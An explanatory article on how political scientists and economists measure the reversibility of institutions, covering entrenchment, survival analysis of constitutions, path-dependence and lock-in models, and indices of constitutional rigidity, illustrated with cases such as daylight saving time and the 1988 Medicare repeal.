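# Measuring how hard institutions are to reverse once established

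## What it means to reverse an institution, and what can be measured

Political scientists and economists use "institution" to mean a lasting set of rules or arrangements that many people act on, such as a law, a constitution, an agency, a regime, a company charter or a technical standard. Some last a few months and others outlive everyone who made them. Researchers have tried to measure the difference by scoring legal texts, recording how long institutions last, comparing votes that were narrowly won with votes that were narrowly lost, and running experiments. Researchers disagree in good part because these methods do not all measure the same thing.

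In December 1973, during a fuel crisis, Congress put the United States on year-round daylight saving time as a trial to run from January 1974 to April 1975. Support fell from 79% that December to 42% by February, according to Smithsonian magazine. The trial lasted until October 1974. A Department of Transportation letter (1974) describes a bill that exempted only the period from the last Sunday in October 1974 to the last Sunday in February 1975. This was a narrower change than the one reported by Fortune (2026), which says Congress repealed the law after a public outcry.

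The older rule, under which most Americans change their clocks twice a year, has been much harder to change. Only 12% of adults favour it and about half oppose it, according to AP-NORC's *Few people support the daylight saving time system* (2025). The Senate passed a bill for permanent daylight saving time in 2022, but the House let it lapse. In July 2026 the House voted overwhelmingly for the change, according to News From The States' *Time for change?* (2026), but several senators were holding the bill up in late October, according to PBS News' *Senate is skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure* (2026).

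Both rules are ordinary federal statutes that Congress can change by the same procedure, so the difference probably lies in the available alternatives. People who disliked the 1974 trial had an obvious alternative in the previous year's schedule, but those who dislike changing the clocks today disagree about which time to keep. AP-NORC found that 56% preferred daylight time and 42% standard time. An earlier survey, which CBS News' *Dislike twice-a-year time changes?* describes, offered the existing system as a third option. About four in ten chose standard time, three in ten daylight time and three in ten the existing system, so no arrangement had a majority even though seven in ten wanted to stop switching.

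### Reversal, restoration and entrenchment

A *reversal* is the removal or replacement of an institution after it has taken effect. A *restoration* is a return to the state of affairs before the institution, which a reversal may or may not bring about. In June 1988 Congress added protection against the costs of catastrophic illness to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The law passed by 328 to 72 in the House and 86 to 11 in the Senate, and lasted about 16 months, according to California Healthline. Better-off retirees fought its surtax of up to $800 a person. Congress then repealed the law by about the same margin that had enacted it, according to Waxman, a member of the House at the time, in *A Catastrophic Attempt to Do Better* (1989). The repealing statute, the U.S. Congress' *Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Repeal Act of 1989*, put back the provisions that the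 1988 law had altered, so the repeal was a restoration in legal terms. It did not restore the earlier political conditions, however, and the fiasco helped to explain why Congress had still not enacted a Medicare drug benefit thirteen years later, according to National Journal's *Remember 'Catastrophic'* (2002).

*Entrenchment* is the degree to which an institution stays in place even when those now in power, or most of those affected, would prefer to change it. Persistence alone does not make an institution entrenched. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, give the example of the law against homicide, which is very old but which nobody would call entrenched, since nearly everyone still wants it. Social Security, the American public pension, is a harder case. If it survives only because voters like it, it is no more entrenched than the homicide law. But if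 a present majority would not enact it again in its current form, and the beneficiaries it created are strong enough to protect it, then it is entrenched, even though no legal rule shields it from repeal. Levinson and Sachs call this *functional* entrenchment, to distinguish it from *formal* entrenchment, which works through rules on voting, legislation and amendment. Lawyers have often used the word more narrowly. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, apply it only to statutes and internal rules that bind later legislative action in the same form.

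"Harder to change" also needs a baseline, and Levinson and Sachs find two in common use. One is a procedure that tracks majority opinion more closely, and the other is how hard the institution was to create. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. The United States Constitution looks entrenched compared with an ordinary statute, but perhaps not compared with the supermajorities needed to adopt it.

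Age is weak evidence of how hard an institution is to reverse, because two laws can last equally long when only one is entrenched. Suppose a country's parliament can repeal any statute by simple majority, and one statute has banned the sale of watered milk for a century. Four-fifths of voters have approved of the ban every year, and if they had turned against it, parliament would have repealed it within the session. A neighbouring country has taxed windows for the same hundred years. Most of its voters have hated the tax for the last eighty, but repeal requires two-thirds of a senate in which the districts with the fewest windows hold half the seats.

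Telling such laws apart requires knowing what people want, and polls are an unreliable guide. Americans have long told pollsters that they would replace the Electoral College, the body of state electors that formally chooses the president. Gallup's *Americans Still Favor Replacing Electoral College System* reports that 58% favour a popular vote and 39% the present system. A poll by Napolitan News Service (2026) found 59% in favour of replacement, but support fell to 42% when the question added that a crowded field might let someone win with 25% or 30% of the vote. The Electoral College is plainly entrenched if the first answer reflects what people want, but if the second does, it may survive because people don't prefer the alternative, much like the clock changes.

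Writers on advanced AI often discuss *lock-in*, and they tend to define it without reference to preferences. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, defines it as a situation in which some feature of the world is stable for a long time, and counts the Great Wall of China as an example. This definition requires only that something survive, so the milk ban would meet it.

### Five quantities

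Questions about how hard an institution is to change can be questions about any of five quantities.

The *stringency* of the rules for change is the one measure here that a researcher can read from a legal text before anyone has attempted a change. For constitutions, it is usually called constitutional rigidity. An amendment to the United States Constitution ordinarily needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. Stringency doesn't fully determine how difficult change is in practice. In *Constitutional Amendment Rules*, Dixon and Holden (2011) consider a voting body that needs a two-thirds majority for change and whose members each decide by tossing a coin. A body of 3 approves the change half the time, a body of 12 does so 19% of the time, and a body of 100 less than 1% of the time, because large bodies rarely stray far from an even split. Scholars disagree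 about how much the written rule matters. Ginsburg and Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), found it a weaker predictor of constitutional change than a country's habits of amendment, while Tsebelis (2025), in *Changing the Rules*, argues that rigidity does reduce the frequency of amendments.

*Observed survival* is simply how long the institution lasts. It mixes together the rules, the popularity of the institution and luck.

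*Counterfactual persistence* is how much more likely an adopted arrangement is to be in place years later than if it had been narrowly rejected. Suppose that 100 measures narrowly pass and 100 similar ones narrowly fail. Twenty years later, 80 of the measures that passed are in force, but so are 50 of those that failed, because their supporters tried again and won. Observed survival is 80%, but the original vote accounts for only 30 percentage points of it. The homicide law would score close to zero, since a legislature that failed to ban murder in one session would surely ban it in the next. Studies of close votes can estimate counterfactual persistence directly.

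*Switching cost* is the effort and expense of moving from the established arrangement to an alternative, including the work of getting everyone to move together. A parliament could change which side of the road people drive on with a single vote, so stringency is low, but switching cost is high because every driver and every junction would have to change on the same night. Switching cost does not include the drawbacks of the alternative itself. If a country adopted permanent daylight time, the one-time work of changing timetables and software would be a switching cost, but the dark mornings every winter would not.

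The last quantity is the *degree of return*, the share of a change that is undone after a reversal. If an indicator of judicial independence stood at 80 before an institution was established, fell to 50 under it, and recovered to 65 after its removal, the return is one half. This assumes that the indicator would have stayed at 80 without the institution. The result also depends on which indicator is used. After the 1988 Medicare law was repealed, the statutes returned almost completely to their earlier state, but Congress's willingness to try again recovered poorly.

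### Hazard rates, half-lives and unfinished lives

Observed survival has the best-developed mathematics of the five, most of it borrowed from medicine and engineering. The central idea is the *hazard rate*, the chance that an institution that has lasted until a given year ends in that year. If 1,000 constitutions reach age fifteen and 27 of them end within the year, the hazard at that age is 27 per 1,000, or 2.7%. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) reports that the hazard for national constitutions peaks at this level, then falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty.

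If the hazard *h* is the same at every age, the share of institutions still alive after *t* years is *e*^(−*ht*). Half of them are gone when *ht* equals the natural logarithm of 2, so

half-life = 0.693 / *h*.

A hazard of 3.6% a year gives a half-life of 0.693 / 0.036, or about 19 years. This matches the figure in the summary of Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. It does not match the curve just quoted, although the same three scholars produced both. A hazard that never rose above 2.7% would leave at least half of all constitutions standing after 25 years. The two figures must rest on different estimates, so it would be a mistake to use one in a calculation based on the other.

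If the hazard is constant, an institution that is two hundred years old is exactly as likely to end next year as one that is two years old. If the hazard falls with age, older institutions are less likely to end, and long forecasts change far more than short ones. For example, one group of institutions might have a constant hazard of 3.6% a year, and another might have the same hazard for the first twenty years and 1% a year afterwards. The two groups have the same half-life, and nobody could tell them apart using only their first twenty years of data. After a century, about 3% of the first group and 22% of the second survive. After two centuries, the figures are roughly 0.07% and 8%.

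The hazard for a group of institutions can fall with age even if no individual institution hardens. Suppose that half of all new agencies are fragile, with a hazard of 10% a year, half are robust, with a hazard of 1%, and no agency's hazard ever changes. The hazard for the whole group starts at 5.5% and drops to about 1.6% by year thirty, because most of the fragile agencies have gone. A forecaster who mistook this for hardening would wrongly expect a fragile agency to become safe if it were kept going for a while.

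Estimates of how long institutions last need to include those that have not ended yet. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 new constitutional systems between 1789 and 2006, of which 192 were still in force when the data stopped. Statisticians call such cases *censored* because their lifespans are known only to exceed some number of years. Leaving them out makes institutions look far more fragile than they are. Suppose six of ten agencies ended after ten years each and the other four are still running after forty. The six closures alone give a hazard of 6 in 60 agency-years, or 10% a year, and a half-life of about seven years. Including the survivors' 160 agency-years lowers the hazard to 6 in 220, or 2.7% a year, and raises the half-life to about 25 years.

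The correction assumes that censored cases have the same prospects as those that researchers continue to follow, as the tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* explains for medical patients. This assumption is reasonable when records stop on an arbitrary date, but doubtful when a state drops out of the data because a neighbour is annexing it, since that is when its constitution is in most danger.

### Reversals that nobody attempts

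Even a complete record of which institutions survived would not show why they survived. People seldom spend money and reputation on a reversal that looks hopeless, so a law may go unchallenged because everybody likes it or because its opponents have given up.

If nobody removes an institution that most people want to keep, the hazard in a given year is the product of three chances: that most people want the institution gone, that somebody then makes a serious attempt to remove it, and that the attempt succeeds. Suppose a majority has a 1% chance each year of turning against the milk ban, and parliament always repeals it when that happens. The hazard is 1%. Now suppose a majority opposes the window tax in 80% of years, opponents make a serious attempt at repeal in one out of twenty of those years, and a quarter of the attempts succeed. The hazard is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.25, which is also 1%. Both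 laws have about a 37% chance of lasting a century, so we can estimate the product from survival data but not the three separate chances.

Counting attempts to reverse an institution is of limited use in measuring how hard it is to reverse. Opponents try when their chances are better, so their success rate overstates the chances of the attempts they forgo. Some recorded attempts are also hardly serious efforts at change. Members of Congress have introduced almost 12,000 unsuccessful proposals to amend the Constitution. Tsebelis cites work by Stohler and colleagues that interprets these as position-taking, in which politicians show where they stand on a change they don't expect to happen. On that interpretation, even a very rigid rule can produce many recorded attempts.

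People also hold back for reasons that have little to do with an institution's merits. Parry (2026) reports in *Trump Reveals Why He Paused the Senate Debate on Daylight Saving Time* that President Trump, who wants permanent daylight time, wrote the day after the November 2026 midterm elections that he had not made "a big deal" of the stalled bill beforehand because certain senators might have lost their races. In Elkins and colleagues' theory of constitutions, a president who expects citizens and other officials to resist a breach of the constitution likewise does not commit one, so the constitution is strongest when there is no contest for a historian to record. Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the list of reversals, such as opinion polls, votes that chance could have tipped either way, or laboratory experiments in which the experimenter sets the preferences.

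### Three levels of change

Whether an institution has been reversed can depend on the level examined. Tsebelis distinguishes three levels by the procedure used to make a change, regardless of how important the result is. Ordinary legislation and court decisions are changes *within the rules*. An *amendment* changes the constitution by the constitution's own procedure. A *replacement* installs a new constitution by a route the old one did not provide, whether by general agreement, revolution or coup.

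When people can't change a rule at one level of law, they often try another. The Equal Rights Amendment, a guarantee of women's rights first introduced in 1923, passed both houses of Congress in 1971 and 1972 but never won the approval of three-quarters of the states. Decades later, the Supreme Court rejected a woman's unequal-pay claim because she had sued too late, and Congress changed the time limit by ordinary statute. A researcher who counted only amendments would record no change on equal rights. Ordinary law can change the clock rules, but changing the Electoral College takes an amendment, so a comparison of how long each has lasted has to account for that difference.

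Elkins and colleagues draw the same procedural line between amendment and replacement, then test whether it matches how much the content changes. Across 92 features of constitutional texts, a new constitution correlates with its predecessor at 0.53, while a constitution after a year of amendments correlates with its earlier version at 0.98. Replacement therefore usually changes more than amendment, but South Korea has overhauled its whole constitution by amendment, and Afghanistan in 1990 made minor changes and called the result a new constitution. A new constitution also doesn't necessarily mean a new regime. By 2007 the Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country, yet Elkins and colleagues consider its regime authoritarian throughout. Colombia, in contrast, went through several changes of regime under a single constitution.

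## Models of why established arrangements resist replacement

A demanding rule for change can be enough to keep an arrangement in place. If no coalition large enough to amend a constitution can agree on a substitute for some provision, the provision stays, and theorists call the set of such provisions the constitution's core. But no such rule protects the twice-yearly clock change or Social Security. Another possible explanation is that voters lose interest in a question once they have settled it. Economists and political scientists have proposed several less obvious mechanisms, each with testable implications.

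### Arrangements that gain value with use

The best-known model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for newcomers who arrive one at a time in an unpredictable order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each newcomer chooses immediately and permanently, considering only what the two options are worth at that moment. Both technologies have *increasing returns*, meaning that each becomes more valuable as more people use it. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can sell one cheaply to build up its following.

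Suppose people who prefer B get a payoff of 8 plus the number of A's users if they choose A, and 10 plus the number of B's users if they choose B, so they choose A only if it leads by more than 2 users. The payoffs are reversed for people who prefer A. While neither option leads by more than 2, each newcomer follows their own taste, and the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability. Eventually one option gets 3 ahead, after nine adopters on average, and everyone after that chooses it. Each option starts with an even chance of winning. If the first adopter prefers A, A's chance rises to two-thirds, and if the second does too, it rises to five-sixths.

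Each additional adopter of the leading option makes a reversal more expensive. When A leads by 3, a subsidy of just over 1 brings B's natural adopters back to B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy must exceed 98 to win them back and 102 to win everybody. Arthur concludes that a government trying to keep two such options in use, such as road and rail, has little room for error, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one drives out the leader.

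The option that wins may not be the better one. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 with each earlier adopter, and B is worth 8 and gains 2. The first adopter takes A, and so does everyone else. The 101st adopter gets 110 from A, but would have got 208 from B if the first hundred had chosen it. Arthur finds that lock-in can be worse when adopters have rational expectations about what others will choose.

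The model is wrong for a particular case if newcomers keep splitting between the options by taste after one has pulled far ahead. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market up to the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of cotton. Showing that a known winner won by accident is harder. Arthur thinks that petrol cars gained their decisive edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two temporarily better designs appeared, and that steam might have done as well with equal development. But Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, expects that petrol would win almost every time if history were run again. Electric cars outsold petrol cars at first, but people could carry petrol in a can to the farms where most Americans lived. All these technologies had increasing returns, so finding increasing returns can't show whether petrol won by accident.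 Evidence from places that chose independently between the same options would be more useful.

### From technologies to politics

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that political institutions are even more prone to increasing returns than technologies are. They are costly to set up, people learn how to work within them, and they are worth more to each person when others use them too. People also back the arrangement they expect to win. Politics adds another source of increasing returns, because officeholders can rewrite the rules to increase their own power.

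Pierson also thinks that the forces that correct mistakes are weaker in politics. A badly designed legislature, unlike a badly run firm, has no competitors to drive it out. Voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result. A politician who replaces an old arrangement also bears the switching costs now, while a successor enjoys the benefits. In 1981, for example, Ronald Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, declined to work on Social Security's long-term finances because he did not want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. However, a government can order everyone to switch together, which a market cannot. Pierson gives the example of Britain's shift to metric units, but considers it modest because the switching costs were low.

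Some of the evidence for this theory shows only that institutions survived. Pierson cites research by Theda Skocpol on very large American voluntary associations, each of which had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above that threshold a century or more later. Increasing returns could explain this, but so could causes that stayed popular. The theory also implies, more specifically, that leaving an institution gets harder the longer it lasts. If comparable institutions are as easy to repeal at thirty years old as at three, increasing returns are not protecting them. The comparison has to allow for fragile institutions disappearing early, which can make it look as if the survivors hardened with age.

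Page distinguishes several claims that writers often group together as path dependence. In one model, an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle at any level, so early draws affect the long run. If the person instead adds a ball of the *opposite* colour, each draw still affects the next, but the share always tends towards half. Evidence that one decision influenced the next therefore doesn't show that it changed the long-run outcome. Even in the same-colour urn, only the numbers of earlier red and black draws matter, not their order. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path", and reserves "path dependence" for processes in which the order can matter too.

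Page also draws on a mathematical result, the ergodic theorem, that makes claims of permanent lock-in hard to justify. If a system has a finite number of possible configurations, fixed chances of moving between them, and some route from each one to every other, its starting point eventually stops mattering, though this can take a long time. Suppose a state that has a policy has a 1% chance each year of dropping it, and a state without the policy has a 1% chance of adopting it. After 20 years, a state that started with the policy is still 67 percentage points more likely to have it than one that started without. This gap, which is the policy's counterfactual persistence, falls to 13 points after a century and 2 after two centuries.

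Increasing returns alone are also not enough to make outcomes depend on history. In one of Page's examples, a salesperson repeatedly visits the same people, offering one of two products each time, and each product becomes more valuable as more of it is sold. Everyone ends up owning both. Lock-in appears when choosing one product makes the other less valuable, or when people can have only one, as Arthur assumes. In politics, limits on money, land, time and political capital have the same effect. An institution that can run alongside its rival for a while should therefore be easier to replace than one that must be removed before its rival can start.

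### Reforms whose winners nobody can identify

A majority can also reject a change that would benefit a majority, even if everyone is rational and nobody has yet invested in the old arrangement. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show how. Take 100 voters and a reform that will give each winner $300 and cost each loser $300. Forty voters know that they will win. Among the other 60, 20 will win and 40 will lose, but nobody knows who. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose

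(20 × $300 − 40 × $300) / 60 = −$100,

and votes against. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained from it and the gains exceed the losses by $6,000.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that hurts most of them. Suppose 10 voters are sure to gain $300, and of the other 90, 20 will gain $300 and 70 will lose $67. Each of the 90 expects to gain about $15, so everyone votes yes. Afterwards the 70 losers know who they are and can repeal the reform. The bias towards the status quo arises because voters find out how they fare under a reform only if it passes. If they reject it, they learn nothing and so reject it again next time.

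The result depends on a voting system that gives everyone an equal vote, regardless of how much they stand to gain or lose. It also requires that winners can't reliably promise to compensate losers. In this model they usually can't, because after the reform the winners are the majority and can vote to stop paying.

Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, which authoritarian governments imposed against the wishes of business and which business later defended. Their model can explain this change of mind, but so can a mechanism that Antonio Ciccone describes in a 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*. He notes that a reform draws people into the activities it benefits, and that they will then vote to keep it even if they would have rejected it knowing exactly who would gain. The two explanations differ on whether telling voters who will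 gain would get a reform passed. If uncertainty is the obstacle, a credible list of the winners should be enough, so a list that changes no votes would point to a different obstacle.

### Policies that create their own defenders

A model of policy persistence has to explain how having a policy changes what people will do to keep it. The usual explanation for the survival of an outdated subsidy, that its recipients lobby to keep it, is incomplete, as Coate and Morris (1995) point out in *Policy Persistence*. A lobby strong enough to defend the subsidy should have been strong enough to obtain it in the first place, in which case the original decision to introduce it made no difference.

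In one model, a firm can operate in either of two sectors but must pay to move between them. Suppose it earns 10 in the ordinary sector, while in the favoured sector it earns 15 with a subsidy and 5 without, and moving costs 3. If the firm is in the ordinary sector, the subsidy is worth 2 to it, because it could pay 3 to move and earn 15 instead of 10. If it has already moved, the subsidy is worth 8, because without it the firm would pay 3 to move back and earn 10, leaving it with 7 instead of 15. The difference is 6, or twice the cost of moving.

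The example also has a politician who values a dollar of campaign contributions as much as a dollar of national wealth, and the subsidy costs taxpayers 12. If the firm hasn't moved, the subsidy lowers national wealth by 10, so the politician wants at least 10 in contributions to enact it, but the firm will pay only 2. If the firm has moved, the subsidy lowers national wealth by only 4, and the firm will pay up to 8. With these numbers, the subsidy exists in the second period if and only if it existed in the first.

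If moving is free, the firm will pay the same whatever happened before, and past policy has no effect on present policy. The mechanism therefore predicts more persistence where beneficiaries have made larger investments that they can't recover. Evidence that subsidies last just as long when recipients have invested nothing would count against this prediction. The model also assumes that taxpayers don't organise and that voters don't respond to the subsidy by electing somebody less open to lobbying. The people who paid for the 1988 Medicare law did organise, and the law was repealed.

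### Elites that outlast the rules

A change in who holds formal power may also make little difference to who gets their way. *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) distinguishes formal power, which comes from constitutions and elections, from *de facto* power, which comes from money, organisation and force. Suppose that a landowning elite gets the labour laws it wants whenever its spending on de facto power exceeds the citizens' strength, which varies by chance from year to year. The elite raises its spending until one more unit would cost more than it brought in. A new constitution then gives everyone the vote, which adds 10 units to the citizens' strength every year. The elite responds by spending 10 units more, because that is now the point beyond which further spending would lose it money, and it gets its way as often as before.

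This offset is exact only if the elite can afford the extra spending, each unit buys as much power as before, and control is worth as much as it was. If democracy limits what money or violence can achieve, the outcome changes. Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical illustration is the American South after the Civil War, where formerly enslaved men gained the vote but planters kept their land and secured cheap labour through intimidation, restrictive laws and eventually disenfranchisement. The model would have failed there if labour laws had moved in the workers' favour with no increase in lobbying or intimidation. A researcher who coded only the formal rules would record slavery and the restricted franchise as reversed in the 1860s and miss much of what persisted.

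### When persistence is a mistake

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that many supposed examples of lock-in are not errors. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, early events determine the outcome but nobody is worse off for it, as when a country happens to drive on the left. In the second degree, people come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew at the time. In the third degree, people fail to take a better option even though they know about it and it is worth the switching cost.

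Suppose an office adopts a filing system and later learns that another would have been worth 50 more. If switching costs 70, the office should keep its system, and the regret is second-degree. If switching costs 30 and everyone knows it, staying is a third-degree error. Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are rare in markets, because anyone who can see a gain of 50 for a cost of 30 has a reason to buy the better technology, patent it, and subsidise its first users. An essay published by FindLaw adds that people can return to choices they abandoned, such as large cars they gave up when fuel was expensive, whereas extinct turtles will not reappear when a shell becomes useful again.

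Pierson accepts that the third degree is the right standard for judging policy, but not for explaining history. A choice that nobody could have improved on at the time may still explain why two countries differ today. Pierson also doubts that markets correct errors as reliably as the objection requires. Much of the benefit of an industrial cluster, for example, goes to firms other than the one that starts it, so no single investor can profit from founding it in the best place. The objection is weaker still for institutions, since nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital against the growth it will bring. The economic historian Paul David, in his essay *Path Dependence*, defines a path-dependent process as one that remains influenced by its past, which leaves open whether the result is efficient.

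The objection matters more for judging persistence than for measuring it. The office that would have to pay 70 to gain 50 is equally stuck whether or not its original choice was a mistake. But an arrangement's long survival cannot show that people should have abandoned it. Showing that requires separate estimates of what the alternative was worth and what switching would have cost, along with evidence of who knew this at the time.

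### Keeping an option open

Replacing an established arrangement is sometimes impossible or very expensive to undo. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) independently showed that this gives even a risk-neutral decision-maker a reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher studied the development of natural areas, but the same reasoning applies to a legislature deciding whether to replace an old institution.

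Suppose a legislature can replace an institution now or wait one period. Replacing it now brings a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the new institution will bring either a gain of 60 or a loss of 50, with equal chances, and everyone will learn which before that period begins. If the replacement is permanent, adopting it now is worth 10 + ½(60) − ½(50) = 15 on average. Waiting gives up the first 10 but lets the legislature adopt the new institution only if the news is good, which is worth ½(60) = 30 on average. A legislature that ignored the coming news would value waiting at only 5, the average second-period result, and would adopt at once. The difference between 30 and 5 is the value of being able to act on the news, which economists call *quasi-option value*.

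If the legislature can repeal the new institution at a cost of *c*, adopting now is worth

10 + ½(60) − ½*c* = 40 − ½*c*,

as long as *c* is below 50, since above that repeal costs more than the loss it avoids. Adopting now beats waiting if repeal costs less than 20. With the same uncertainty and the same expected benefits, the right decision therefore depends on how hard the new institution would be to reverse. If governments delayed just as long over changes that they could cheaply undo, option value would not explain their caution.

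The argument for waiting also depends on the news arriving whether or not the legislature acts. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, people find out who gains from a reform only by trying it. If that were true here, a legislature that waited would know no more in the second period than in the first, and waiting would be worth 5. Adopting the reform now would be better even if the legislature could never repeal it.

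## Scoring how hard constitutions are to amend from their text

A legislature deciding whether to adopt a new institution would like to know how hard it would be to repeal. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to estimate this for constitutions by converting their written amendment rules into rigidity scores. The scores often differ on which constitutions are the most rigid.

### What the indices count

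Most of the indices use two features of an amendment rule, the size of the majority it requires and the number of people or bodies that must agree. Political scientists call each of these people or bodies a *veto player*. Tsebelis (2021), reviewing earlier indices in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, describes those of Lutz (1994) and Lijphart (1999) as concentrating on majorities. Lutz scored the constitutions of the 50 American states and 32 countries, while Lijphart sorted countries into four groups by the majority they require. Anckar and Karvonen (2002) concentrated on who must agree. Rasch and Congleton (2006) built one index of consensus and another that counts the points of agreement within central government. Lorenz (2005), who could not apply Lutz's scoring to new countries, combined the type of majority with the number of votes or actors.

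La Porta and colleagues (2004) gave a constitution one point for each of these approvals that an amendment needs: a majority of the legislature, the head of state, and a referendum. They added a point for each of these further hurdles: a legislative majority above 66%, the consent of both houses, votes in two successive legislatures, and the consent of most state legislatures. Germany requires two-thirds of both chambers, so it scores 3. Greece requires votes in two successive parliaments, one by three-fifths and one by simple majority, so it scores 2. The checklist therefore rates Germany as more rigid, but Tsebelis's own index places Greece well above Germany because it counts the second parliament's vote as a whole additional hurdle.

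In 2009, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton measured each constitution's flexibility for the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of the world's constitutions. They estimated statistically how the amendment rate depends on amendment procedures and on conditions such as ethnic composition and economic development, then used the estimates to score each constitution. This method weights each hurdle by its estimated effect on amendment rates, whereas the weights in a checklist are guesses. But the resulting score already contains information about how often countries amend their constitutions, so researchers can't use it to test whether rigidity makes amendments rarer.

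When Ginsburg and Melton later compared the available indices, only three pairs had a correlation above 0.5, and the project's measure was negatively correlated with Lorenz's. Tsebelis (2025), in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, compared a newer index of his own with seven others:

| Index | Correlation with Tsebelis's index | Countries in common |
|---|---|---|
| Ginsburg and Melton | 0.09 | 66 |
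| Anckar and Karvonen | 0.16 | 52 |
| Lijphart | 0.23 | 26 |
| La Porta and colleagues | 0.44 | 41 |
| Lorenz | 0.59 | 34 |
| Lutz | 0.62 | 23 |
| Rasch and Congleton | 0.78 | 17 |

The highest correlations come from the smallest samples. With only 17 countries, a correlation of 0.78 is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.9.

Much of the disagreement between indices probably arises because constitution-writers tend to use large majorities and multiple veto players as substitutes. Among countries where only one body has to approve an amendment, 89% require a majority of at least two-thirds in that body. The share is 63% where two bodies must approve and 52% where three must. Countries with one approving body therefore tend to rank as the most rigid on an index of majority size and the least rigid on an index of veto players.

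### The constitutional core

A rule requiring five votes out of seven may block every change in one parliament and hardly any in another, depending on how much the members' preferences differ. The size of the constitution's core, the set of provisions that no large enough coalition can agree to replace, therefore depends on preferences as well as rules.

Tsebelis (2025), in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, illustrates the core, the range of provisions that cannot be amended, with seven legislators whose preferred positions are the points 1 to 7 on a line. Each legislator votes for any proposal that is closer to their own position than the existing provision is. If an amendment needs five votes, a provision at 2.5 can be moved to the right, because legislators 3 to 7 all want to move it that way. A provision at 3 stays, because only legislators 4 to 7 want to move it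 right and only 1 and 2 want to move it left. The same is true of every point from 3 to 5, so the core runs from 3 to 5. If an amendment needs six votes, the core runs from 2 to 6.

Now suppose that most of the legislature moves far to the right. Legislators 1 and 2 stay where they were, but 3 moves to 3.5, 4 moves to 6, and the other three move to 8, 9 and 10. The five-vote rule still requires the consent of the legislator now at 3.5, so the only previously safe provisions now open to amendment are those between 3 and 3.5. Under the six-vote rule, all of them remain safe because the legislator at 2 must agree and hasn't moved, so a large swing in opinion can leave a constitution unchanged.

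Requiring the consent of a second chamber or of voters in a referendum can enlarge the core, the set of provisions that no route can change, but can't shrink it. Offering an alternative route has the opposite effect, since it may open some of those provisions to change. Italy's constitution can be amended by two-thirds of both chambers, or by majorities in both followed by a referendum. Prime minister Matteo Renzi's constitutional reform would have greatly reduced the Senate's powers, so two-thirds of the senators were unlikely to vote for it, and he chose the referendum, which he lost.

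When opinions differ along more than one dimension, a body that decides by simple majority often has no core, meaning that whatever the provision says, some majority prefers something else. The outcome then depends largely on who gets to make the proposal.

### Turning the rules into a number

Tsebelis's index uses only the amendment rules, because nobody has data on where the politicians of a hundred countries stand on every constitutional question. It first adds up the share of the vote that an amendment needs in each elected body. A simple majority in parliament counts as 0.5, and so does a referendum or the approval of an elected president. Greece requires a three-fifths vote in one parliament and a simple majority in the other, so its sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10.

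If two chambers of the same legislature must agree, the index does not add a second threshold. It multiplies the first by 1 + *d*, where *d* is the distance between the party shares in the two chambers:

*d* = √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + …].

Here *x*₁ is the first party's share of one chamber and *y*₁ its share of the other, and so on for each party. If both chambers have the same make-up, *d* is zero and the second chamber adds nothing. If one party has 60% of the lower house and 40% of the upper, and its only rival has the reverse, *d* is 0.283. Germany's chambers were about this far apart at the end of 2013, with a *d* of 0.281. Germany requires two-thirds in both, so its score at this stage is

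⅔ × 1.281 = 0.854.

The index then adds 0.01 for each minor provision that makes amendment harder, such as a quorum or a waiting period, and subtracts 0.01 for each that makes it easier. Germany gains 0.01 because it requires two-thirds of all members, not just of those present, which brings its final score to 0.864. Greece gains 0.01 because the first parliament must vote twice, and loses 0.01 because the constitution provides an alternative procedure, so it stays at 1.10. Across 103 democracies, the scores run from 0.5 to 1.85 and average 0.89.

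Some of these weights are hard to defend as measures of difficulty. A country scores about 0.75 if an amendment needs three-quarters of a single chamber, as in Bulgaria and Mongolia, and 1.0 if it needs simple majorities in parliament and in a referendum. Yet an opposition with 26% of the seats can block any amendment under the first rule, while a popular government with a bare parliamentary majority can pass one under the second.

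Chile shows how far the index can depart from the theory behind it. The constitution in force there in 2013 offered three routes to amendment, and Tsebelis finds that together they left every provision open to change. The core was therefore empty, which ought to make the constitution one of the most flexible in the world. But the index scores only the route listed first and subtracts just 0.01 for having others, so Chile gets 1.19, well above average. An attempt to revise the constitution in 2017 used the first route and failed, so the high score may be closer to what happened than the theory is.

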